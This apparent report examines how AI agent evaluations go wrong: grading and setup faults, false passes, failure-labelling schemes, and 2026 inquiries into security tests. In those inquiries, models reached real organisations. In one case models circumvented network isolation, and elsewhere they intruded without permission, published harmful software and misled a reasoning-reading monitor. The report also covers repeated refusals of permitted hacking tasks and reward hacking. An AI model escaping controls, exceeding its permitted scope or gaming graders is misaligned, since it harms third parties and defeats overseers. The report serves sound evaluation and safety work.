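| Some providers enforced lower output limits than they advertised | Answers broke off, and correct ones were lost | Provider |
| OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini | Several scaffolds stopped working | Provider's change, which the tester had to notice |
| LiteLLM, software that connects testers to many models, at first did not support GPT-5's reasoning | Testers could not use the model's full ability through it | Tester's software |
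| AssistantBench, a web-search benchmark, told agents not to guess | Claude Opus 4.1 withheld correct answers it had found | Task's author |
| A scaffold for τ-Bench contained leaked data | Its results were invalid, and HAL discarded them | Scaffold |
| Someone apparently left future code changes in a SWE-bench environment | The model IQuest-Coder copied existing fixes and beat larger rivals | Tester |

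A fault can arise from combining two people's work. Kirgis and colleagues describe a benchmark prompt that asked agents to abstain when uncertain, used with a scaffold prompt that encouraged them to return as much context as possible. Either instruction might be sensible alone. The tester who combined them was best placed to notice the conflict, since only she had both prompts.

Kirgis and colleagues also cite evaluations in which errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks. Such errors are a good place to start when reviewing a failed run, but they do not show that a bad setup caused the failure. In Zhao and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, visible errors were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones.

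Some setup faults leave no trace in a log. Kapoor and colleagues found that providers sometimes replace a model's weights without changing its name or telling anyone, and that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers, may serve versions compressed to different degrees under one name. A reviewer would see an ordinary transcript from a somewhat worse model. To detect the problem, a tester would have to compare the score with a known result, as Epoch AI does when it tests providers.

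OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Each model's score on the full set could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

### Correct answers graded as wrong

Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95% after a change of scaffold and corrections to the grading. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a statement from the HAL team, reports that switching from the team's own scaffold to Claude Code raised the score by 36 points, to 78%, and that correcting the grading added the other 17.

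The researcher Nicholas Carlini had run the model in Claude Code and reported the grading faults to the team, which spent three days checking them. The benchmark's developers had reproduced each paper three times by hand and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of a further run. The interval's width depends on how much the three results vary, so when a paper's code always gave the same number, the interval shrank to a single point and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some other tasks had questions so vague that an agent could reasonably interpret them in more than one way.

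These problems affected eight tasks, and the team marked Opus 4.5 correct on all of them after reading its answers. It removed a ninth task because the paper's data had disappeared from the web. The scores correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the corrections and 42 of 44 afterwards. The task authors made the grading mistakes. The missing data was not an error when the benchmark was new, but a tester who runs an old benchmark has to check that its tasks can still be solved.

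The scaffold's effect varied by model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the team's own scaffold but only 42% in Claude Code. Switching every model to Claude Code to be fair to Opus 4.5 would therefore have been less fair to Opus 4.1.

The correction also made the comparison between models uneven, because the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows a manually validated score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code but only automatic scores for the other agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in the same scaffold, which is 16 points below Opus 4.5's automatic score and 33 points below its validated score of 95.5%. Some of Sonnet's failures may also have been rounding errors, but the leaderboard does not show whether they were.

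Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in the scoring of HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. METR both wrote the scoring and ran the evaluation, so distinguishing author from tester is of little use here.

METR later revised its tasks more thoroughly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new suite, for which METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It generally removed or updated a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily get a good score without doing the work. METR summarises results as a *50% time horizon*, the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. With the new suite, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These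 changes show that a revision can lower scores as well as raise them, but they do not measure the effect of the corrections alone, because the suite also gained new tasks.

At the same time, METR moved to a different harness and ran five models on the old tasks in both. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes in the old harness and 164 in the new one, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. In a task-by-task comparison, o3 and GPT-4o did better in the old harness by a statistically significant margin, but the difference for Sonnet 4.5 was not significant. An auditor who saw only Sonnet 4.5's increase might have concluded that the old harness was holding the model back.

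### Refusals in 6,390 security runs

UK AISI found many runs in which the agent had hardly tried to do the task, unlike the agents in the audits of τ-Bench and CORE-Bench. It tested nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, on 71 hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model attempted each exercise ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs. The models came from two developers, and AISI identifies them only by a letter for the developer and a number for the order of release.

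The reviewers read failed runs from ten tasks, then used simple programs to measure features of all the runs, such as length and tool use, and had GPT-4.1 check a subset for particular statements. Run length, one of the simplest measures, was the most revealing. About 30% of model B4's runs were around 800 messages long, and in those runs 95% of the model's messages were a variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this sentence in the tool for submitting flags, and the harness marked each refusal as an incorrect flag. B4 used the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

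AISI concluded that it could not tell whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had refused. The refusals were the model's own behaviour, and a company that wanted to hire out B4 for security work would be right to count them as failures. But treating them as evidence that B4 was unable to solve the tasks would have been the tester's error. The distinction matters in a safety evaluation because someone else may find a way around the refusals.

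AISI's main score is the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts, so how much refusals lower it depends on how they are distributed across tasks. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt at every task would solve 89% of tasks. If it refused three of the ten attempts at each task, it would solve 79%. If it instead refused all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, it would solve 62%. B4 may have been closer to the last case. In a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used its main programming tools on seven.

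A1, B2 and B3 gave up more gradually. They attempted the task, then declared it impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long farewells. An agent could not end the run by giving up. Whenever it sent a message without a tool call, the scaffold told it to continue, and the run ended only when the agent found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. AISI suspects that better prompts might have kept these models working, which would mean that part of the failure was due to elicitation, but it did not test this.

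In one run, A1's final message attributed the failure to a lack of access to the program it was supposed to analyse. To classify that run, a reviewer would have to check whether the program was missing. If so, the tester or the task's author caused the failure; otherwise, the model did.

AISI also found that A3 and A4 hardly reasoned at all, even though it had set the reasoning models to "high", with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning per message. The configuration was as AISI intended, so checking the settings before the run would not have exposed the problem. More reasoning might not have helped, since Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs.

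AISI's audit showed that B4's result was unreliable, but not how much higher a valid result would be, because AISI did not rerun the affected attempts.

### Passes need the same scrutiny

An audit that reads only failures can change a fail into a pass but never a pass into a fail, so it can only raise a score. In the formula for observed success, it reduces e but leaves h, the share of would-be failures recorded as passes, untouched. Even a perfect audit of the failures gives

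p + (1 − p)h

which is higher than the true rate p whenever there are any false passes.

An audit that reopens only recorded failures can make an accurate score worse. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs (p = 0.60), and testers record 10% of its successes as failures (e = 0.10) and 15% of its failures as passes (h = 0.15). Six of every 100 runs are then false failures and six are false passes, so the observed score is 60%, which is correct. Reviewers who find all six false failures will raise it to 66%. If they also find the six false passes, the score returns to 60% and the individual records are correct too. Reviewers who are too forgiving also raise h, which inflates the scores of weak agents most.

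The τ-Bench rule stops at the first pass, so it can never flag a task that every agent passes, even if the answer key accepts wrong actions. Dropping a faulty task removes any false passes on that task, but false passes on the other 25 tasks still count toward the 40.0%.

False passes are common enough to matter. The HAL team notes in its statement on CORE-Bench that τ-Bench once counted empty responses as successes. In HAL's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, and got credit for solving the task. Both are faults in the task or its environment. The leaked data in the τ-Bench scaffold could also have produced false passes. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak only after spending a significant amount on the runs.

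A program can also pass work that a person would reject. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real software issues, and the agent passed the tests written by the projects' maintainers 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's reviewers examined 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge. Part of the reason is that the tests check whether the code works, while a project also needs code that other people can read and maintain. Nobody made a mistake in running the tests, but a tester who reported 38% as the share of issues the agent could resolve unaided would overstate its usefulness.

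METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its current routine, which checks for both failures and successes that don't reflect a model's ability. The evaluators first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then start six runs of each task in a separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all, and restart runs when the infrastructure breaks. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and search for *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting the grading. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers examine these before METR changes a score. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

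METR's most recent inflationary error, described in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), was a mistake in the statistical model that turns passes and fails into time horizons. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Reading logs would not have caught the mistake, because the published figures would have been too high even if every run had been valid and every grade correct.

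Successful runs also help test explanations of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a suspected problem occurs in passing and failing runs before blaming it for the failures. A reviewer who has read only the failures cannot make this comparison. If a missing package appears in 40% of failed runs and 40% of successful ones, it probably did not decide the outcome.

Some important behaviour does not show up in the score. In 13 of the τ-Bench tasks that remained after the audit, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues looked for every run in which the agent gave in. GPT-4 Turbo did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar.

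### Whether better benchmarks would make audits unnecessary

Most of the faults these audits found came from badly made tasks, so evaluators should arguably fix the benchmarks and skip the audits. The τ-Bench findings partly support this, because working through the tasks before publication could have exposed a mismatched name or a cancellation that the airline's own policy forbids.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a properly built benchmark would in theory need no audit, but they argue that tasks are getting longer, success is getting harder to define, and no author can foresee every route an agent will take. CORE-Bench's authors checked their tasks by hand but missed flaws in the grading. The best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, and few runs got far enough to reveal these flaws. Opus 4.5 later solved some tasks by correct methods that the authors had not anticipated,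 and the grader rejected those solutions. According to the HAL team, automatic grading worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, and people had to grade the rest.

Better tasks also would not prevent errors in running them. Even a perfect benchmark would give a distorted score if a server truncated its replies, a reasoning setting had no effect, or a tester recorded a refusal as inability.

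Cost is a more serious objection. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reading million-token logs several times is expensive, and that an evaluator with a fixed budget might prefer to pay for more runs. They answer that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. This is right when the concern is systematic error, which more runs cannot remove, but more runs are a better use of the budget when the concern is chance variation.

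By AISI's figures, checking 90 failed runs for one kind of statement cost about £30, or 33 pence per run. At that rate, checking all 6,390 runs would cost about £2,100 for each question reviewers asked, and probably less, because successful runs tended to be shorter.

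## Inquiries into the misconfigured security tests of 2026

Benchmark auditors check whether a model was fairly marked as failing. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers faced a harder version of that question after models they were testing for hacking ability attacked real organisations through an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises run with the security company Irregular, which assesses models before their release. The models were supposed to attack a fictional company inside a closed simulation. Instead, some entered real organisations' systems without permission, and in some runs they took or changed data there. One model also published harmful software that ran on 15 outside machines.

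### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the internet connection was open.

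The count later rose to four. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed, including an incident from January. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

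OpenAI (2026) gives a similar account of a test in which a model attacked a real website because the site's domain matched the fictional company's name. It attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration and notes that the model did not have to break out of anything. Google did not confirm three incidents from May until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, as saying that Gemini thought the websites were part of the test and that "the model stopped" in all three cases. Google had considered public disclosure unnecessary because the companies suffered no damage. Meta said that its own case involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three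 Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to one fault in a single evaluation scenario. The firm's engineers had checked that no real company used the fictional name, but they missed a little-known domain. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, has blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that the isolation guards "were not set up as they were intended". He also said the models had not subverted any safeguards.

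Irregular's account does not entirely fit Anthropic's. Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of them. The accounts would be compatible if several scenarios shared the same open connection. Lahav said his company had fixed the problem on the day it happened. He must have meant the day it was discovered, since a model had already got online in January.

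It is also unclear who made the mistake. Anthropic's prompt told Claude it had no internet access, while Irregular had built the environment, and Anthropic calls the mismatch a misunderstanding between the two companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. If so, the prompt may have been wrong. Lahav's statement suggests the error was in the network. In either case, the instructions contradicted the environment, and nobody compared them before the runs began.

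### Open connections and escapes

A model can get online during a test because someone left a connection open or because the model defeated the controls meant to keep it offline. The Hugging Face incident was the second kind. OpenAI describes the environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models circumvented these controls and exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. OpenAI ran that evaluation itself and says the Irregular case is separate, so The Irish Times is wrong to link Irregular to the Hugging Face breach.

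In Irregular's tests, the models would have stayed offline if the testers had carried out their plan. In the Hugging Face case, the isolation was in place and the models defeated it. OpenAI is responsible for the design it chose, and a stronger one might have held. But if every barrier that a model can defeat counted as a tester's mistake, no escape could count as evidence about the model.

Testers can also leave a connection open on purpose. In late July, UK AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. UK AISI still recorded 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. Nobody had misinformed these agents about their internet access, so a false belief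 that they were offline cannot explain what they did. However, the instructions did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, which UK AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

### The case against the configuration

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to break into a target, but had not limited where it could look. Such exercises normally include realistic details, so a convincing website was not clear proof of a mistake. Anthropic called the models' conclusion that everything was simulated "arguably" reasonable.

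The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. *Humans must always be responsible for AI*, a 2026 opinion article in The Irish Times, argues that people set the parameters agents act within and are responsible for setting them correctly.

Models from four companies got into trouble in one firm's tests, which makes the shared test environment a more likely cause than a peculiarity of any one model. This does not rule out a weakness that all the models share.

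Irregular goes further and says that the matching-name incident reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site's security was so poor that most leading models could have broken in. This is a good argument about capabilities, but it leaves open whether the models should have attacked the site.

Irregular also reports that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A model that is making progress inside the simulation has little reason to look elsewhere, so this figure does not measure how models behave once they have run out of legitimate options.

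### The case against the models' conduct

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It still called the configuration error the immediate cause, but said the error had also exposed a failure in the models. It described this failure as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

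The change is based partly on evidence from Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. The corresponding figures for an unreleased research model were 66% and 31% while it was testing whether the internet was real.

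These gaps probably overstate the bias. The separate copies saw the results without the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic also asked them directly whether each result was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself and ignored it 27% of the time. The comparison mixes biased reasoning with the effect of the testers' mistake.

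Claude Opus 4.7's conduct is harder to excuse. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and almost never checked. When Anthropic later asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had. The setup still made the assumption more plausible, since anything reachable on a supposedly closed test network might seem to be part of the exercise.

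Anthropic's revised view deserves some weight because it is less flattering to the company than its first. But the company was investigating its own models, and it relied heavily on other language models to classify their answers. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

### Changing one cause at a time

A counterfactual test is a way of judging what would have happened if only one of the causes had been different. If someone had closed the connection and changed nothing else, the models could not have reached any outside organisation, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred. But the models' tendencies would have remained, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how severe they were.

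Better instructions would have had a less certain effect. When Anthropic altered the text and restarted the models from points in the original runs, the results differed between models.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Acted on the real target in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | Acted on it in 23%, almost always only reading |
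| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | Did not act on it |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets just before a harmful action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the systems were real | No clear change in its actions |
| Research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone |

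A clear prohibition would probably have stopped Opus 4.7. Mythos 5's run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a prohibition at the start might have lost its effect, but it might also have kept the model from starting the harmful plan at all. The replays cannot show which, because they began after the model had already gone online.

The last row concerns another fault in the setup. The environment automatically switched off the research model's target after 24 hours, and the model looked for a replacement. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system. A working way to end the task might have prevented the harm in both cases, even with the internet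 connection open.

With the same setup, a model that checked whether it had permission before touching an unfamiliar system would have prevented the intrusions. A model that stopped after recognising a real company would only have limited them. Google emphasises that Gemini stopped, but Gemini had already gained access by then. The research model also stopped by itself, which Anthropic first took as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

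Replacing the model also gives mixed results. Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of replays from the point where it committed to its plan, while the newer Claude Opus 5 declined every time. In replays from the research model's decision point, Opus 5 almost never declined. These replays covered a single turn and made Opus 5 continue from another model's earlier actions, so they only roughly indicate what it would have done from the start.

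The intrusions therefore needed both the open connection and the models' conduct. Assigning each a percentage of the blame makes little sense, because correcting either could have prevented the same harm. Which cause matters more depends on the question. A firm that wants to protect outsiders should close the connection first, because that works for every model. Someone deciding whether to release Mythos 5 needs to know about its conduct, since users will also make mistakes in their setups. For an evaluator measuring hacking ability, the research model's failure to find the flag after its target disappeared is not a valid result. A record that allows only one cause per failure would lose some of this information.

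Human decisions about training also contributed to the models' conduct. For the final version of Mythos 5, Anthropic had removed some training exercises that taught models to accept failure on impossible tasks, partly because employees found the model more usable without them. It now considers the removal a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

### Finding the affected runs

The inquiries first needed a list of the runs that had used the faulty configuration. Anthropic had to reconstruct it by searching transcripts, and its first attempt missed a whole set of runs. Finding the affected runs would have been much easier if each run's record had included its actual network access. The system itself would have had to log this, since a copy of the prompt would only have contained the statement that there was no internet access.

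A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of each run, listing the version of the environment or harness, the network policy, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and a reference to the stored logs. It also suggests that customers should be able to ask which of their past runs used a configuration that later proved faulty. This would have been useful here, because a fault that one developer found affected tests for at least three others. Google learned in late July about incidents from May.

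The evidence was also divided between companies. Globes, an Israeli newspaper, reported in August that each developer investigated its own part and that lawyers had to work out whether Irregular could share its logs and transcripts. Irregular now recommends agreeing on rules for sharing such evidence before an evaluation starts. It also plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers. Before each run, it plans to check fictional names again, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last check.

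Investigators with complete logs can still be misled if they trust the model's explanations. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Investigators should therefore check the model's actions separately from what it wrote about its situation.

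A list of affected runs would also show which scores need rechecking. The inquiries focused on harm to outsiders, but an open connection can also let a model look up answers, as some agents did in the HAL evaluations. A search for attacks on real companies would probably miss the resulting false passes.

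## How causes of failure are recorded, and how reliable the labels are

The intrusions in Irregular's tests needed both an open connection and a model that would use it, but most schemes for labelling failed runs record only one main cause. A person or a language model reads the log and names the error that decided the outcome. Researchers then count the labels to see where agents go wrong. If a tester's mistake gets the wrong label, they count it as evidence about the model.

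### The earliest decisive error

A common definition of the cause of a failed run is the earliest error whose correction would have changed the result. A reader applies this counterfactual test by imagining one error corrected and everything before it unchanged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a bad plan, edits the wrong part of a program, runs a test from the wrong directory and misreads the result. These are four errors, but the plan is the cause if it misdirected all the later work.

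Several errors in one run can pass this test. In the sales run, the agent would probably have produced the total if the tester had granted the permission at the start, or had read the agent's request for access before ending the run. Both mistakes were decisive, and under the rule the forgotten permission is selected only because it came earlier.

Setup comes before anything the agent does, so under the rule a decisive setup mistake should count as the cause of failure. But many schemes require the reader to identify the cause by a numbered step in the log. Setup mistakes happen before step 1, and early stops and misread answers come after the last step, so none of them has a number.

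The test can also find no cause when two mistakes are each enough to produce a "fail". If the sales tester had forgotten the permission and put the wrong total in her answer key, correcting either mistake alone would still have left a "fail". A reader would have to imagine correcting both to find the cause.

Agents also vary from run to run, so nobody can be sure that a corrected run would have succeeded. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran each of 432 agent configurations five times on each of four scientific tasks. On the three tasks they pooled, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. A more careful version of the definition therefore compares two probabilities:

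effect of an error = P(success if corrected) − P(success as it happened)

Both values are conditional on the same earlier steps. A single log shows only one outcome, so a reader has to guess both values unless someone restarts the agent from that point many times, as Shen and colleagues did with software-repair runs.

Researchers also disagree about how to label errors that the agent later overcomes. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the cause as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. It compares its labels with those in Who&When, a dataset introduced by *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). In one run, Who&When marks an error that the coordinating agent overcame by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. *AGENTRX* marks a later step, which involved a hallucinated file path. Combining the two datasets would therefore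 mix labels that mean different things.

### Where each scheme puts the tester

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues, classifies failures in systems where several agents work together. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they derived it from 150 logs with expert annotators, whose labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), and their full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated logs from seven agent frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as problems in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of results.

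*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists failure modes including step repetition, failure to ask for clarification, premature termination and incorrect verification. These names describe what agents did. "Premature termination" means that an agent stopped too soon, but a hurried reader could easily apply it to a run that the tester stopped.

A failure that has no matching label tends to be given the closest one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to agents that estimate probabilities together. One of the failures fits no single mode cleanly, and the paper assigns it to mode 2.4, which it describes as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target. *Think Locally* uses mode 2.4 for withholding information, so counts of mode 2.4 from the two papers would not be comparable.

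Each label in Who&When gives the responsible agent, the step where the error occurred and a written explanation, with no set list of causes. An annotator could mention a tester in the explanation but can mark only an agent as responsible.

Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs from customer service, cloud fault diagnosis, web and file tasks, and a mixed sample from MAST and Who&When. Five of their nine categories describe an agent's own mistakes, such as misreading a tool's output. The other four are an under-specified request, a request the agent has no tool for, a block by a safety policy or access restriction, and a system failure such as an unreachable server. No category is specifically for tester or grader error, but a tester could cause any of those four problems.

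By the published percentages, 45 of the 170 runs (26%) have one of those four labels. The share is 41% in customer service and 4% in the mixed sample. These figures do not measure tester error, because the labels do not show who was responsible. A vague request may come from the task's author or the simulated customer, and the agent might have been able to ask for the missing detail.

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) gives each failure a primary cause and, where needed, secondary ones, chosen from stages of the agent's work (such as planning, memory and tool selection) and types of attack. Nag and colleagues applied this scheme to 45 runs, with five models attempting nine tasks each. The scheme has no category for the tester, the harness or the grader, although they had to fix faults in their own apparatus before the reported runs. The settings for GPT-5 did not suit the model,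 a limit on response length cut off some of the judge's evaluations, and a bug could cause the rest of a model's tasks to be skipped after one failed. If they had missed one of these faults, they would have had to attribute any resulting failure to a stage of the agent's work or leave it unexplained.

Wiedmann and colleagues, who have released 18,240 runs, derived their categories from descriptions of the runs instead of fixing them in advance. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, described each run in free text along six dimensions, one of which was the single root error. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and the judge merged the groups into at most eight categories per dimension. The judge can record that a run has no identifiable error, and it could write that a permission was missing. But the software adds any description that fits no group to the most similar one, so a rare cause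 can disappear at that stage.

The last column gives the label that a reader would probably choose for the sales run under each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | What a label contains | Probable label for the sales run |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Failure modes from a list of 14 | No good match, or "premature termination" |
| Who&When | Responsible agent, step and written reason | The only agent, at one of its refused queries |
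| AgentRx | One of nine categories, and a step | "Guardrails Triggered", which covers access restrictions |
| AgentAudit | A primary cause and any secondary causes | A tool failure |
| *Agents Are Systems* | One root error in free text, later grouped | A missing permission, perhaps merged into a broader group |

Only the free-text description and the AgentRx label point towards the permission, and neither includes the person who forgot it.

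#### Why the tester is missing

Researchers usually derive these categories by reading logs and naming the failures they find. Most of the logs come from automated runs, in which no person watches, helps or stops the agent, so researchers have few tester errors to name.

Small samples can also miss rare causes of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) draws random samples from 3,211 failed runs. Samples of 50 runs contained all 17 of the broader categories but only 81% of the 26 detailed labels, and it took 2,000 runs to find 99% of those labels. If tester errors caused 1% of failures, a sample of 50 would contain none about 60% of the time. A larger sample of fully automated runs would not reveal these errors, because no human tester takes part in them.

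Even an accurate label can leave out the tester's part in a failure. In one of Wiedmann and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to estimate the redshift of galaxies, a measure related to their distance, by finding and running a specialist model. When the agent received only the task description, about nine in ten completed runs did no better than a trivial answer, allowing for a margin. With a full recipe, no completed run failed in this way. Someone reading a failed log might correctly record that the agent prepared the images wrongly, yet supplying the recipe would also have prevented the failure. Withholding the recipe was part of the experiment, not a tester error, but a tester who forgot to attach it would produce the same kind of log, and readers would give it the same label.

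### How closely readers agree

Researchers often measure the reliability of labels with Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure used above for the two τ-Bench audits:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In an illustrative case, two readers each decide whether the tester caused 100 failures.

| | Reader B: tester | Reader B: not tester |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: tester** | 10 | 10 |
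| **Reader A: not tester** | 10 | 70 |

The two readers agree on 80 of the 100 failures. Each labels 20% of the failures "tester", so if their labels were unrelated, both would choose "tester" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures and "not tester" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Of the 30 failures that at least one reader blamed on the tester, both readers blamed the tester for only ten. Each reader's total was 20, so the labels would look reliable to someone who saw only the totals.

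Kappa also depends on how common a label is. If both readers had said "tester" for 40 failures and "not tester" for another 40, and had disagreed on the remaining 20, with each saying "tester" for half of them, raw agreement would still be 80% but kappa would be 0.6. If both had given every failure the same label, kappa would be undefined despite complete agreement, because the formula would divide by zero. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the table of counts used to calculate it.

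Three annotators tested the AgentRx categories on 30 runs, and kappa for each pair was between 0.87 and 0.93. This is high, but the runs came from the same three sources that Barke and colleagues used to develop the categories. With 30 runs, one disagreement changes a pair's raw agreement by more than three percentage points.

Agreement can be much lower when a label requires more interpretation. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studies how cooperating agents fail, for example by stating a count without confirming it. Four experts judged whether agents had grounded what they told each other, and their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers) was 0.398, close to the illustrative case.

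High agreement shows that readers apply a rule in the same way, but they can all be wrong about the cause. If every reader labelled the sales run "Guardrails Triggered", they would agree perfectly, but the record would still leave out the tester. Jarmak makes the same distinction about a scheme by Raj and colleagues, which sorts 41 failure modes by where the fault arose and which component needs repair. The best of four automated judges reached a kappa of 0.76 with human labels, which she treats as evidence that the labels are reproducible, not that they identify the true cause.

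### How accurate automated labels are

Reading logs is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average run, or 62.5 hours for all 170. An automated version of their method costs about 18 cents per run in its cheaper form, so it is very tempting to let a model do the labelling.

The table compares automated labels with human ones. Jarmak reports the figures for Who&When, for a later method by Ma and colleagues, and for TRAIL, a set of expert-annotated logs by Deshpande and colleagues. The AgentRx rows all use the same setting because the best setting differs between datasets and between the two measures.

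| Method and data | Logs | Correct step or location | Correct agent or category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original methods, Who&When | Failures from 127 systems | 14.2% | 53.5% (agent) |
| Ma and colleagues, same family of benchmarks | – | 36.2% | – |
| Best model tested, TRAIL | 148 | 11% | – |
| AgentRx, customer service | 39 | 39.3% | 47.0% (category) |
| AgentRx, cloud faults | 42 | 80.2% | 59.5% (category) |
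| AgentRx, web and file tasks | 44 | 35.6% | 42.4% (category) |
| AgentRx, mixed sample | 45 | 61.5% | 59.3% (category) |

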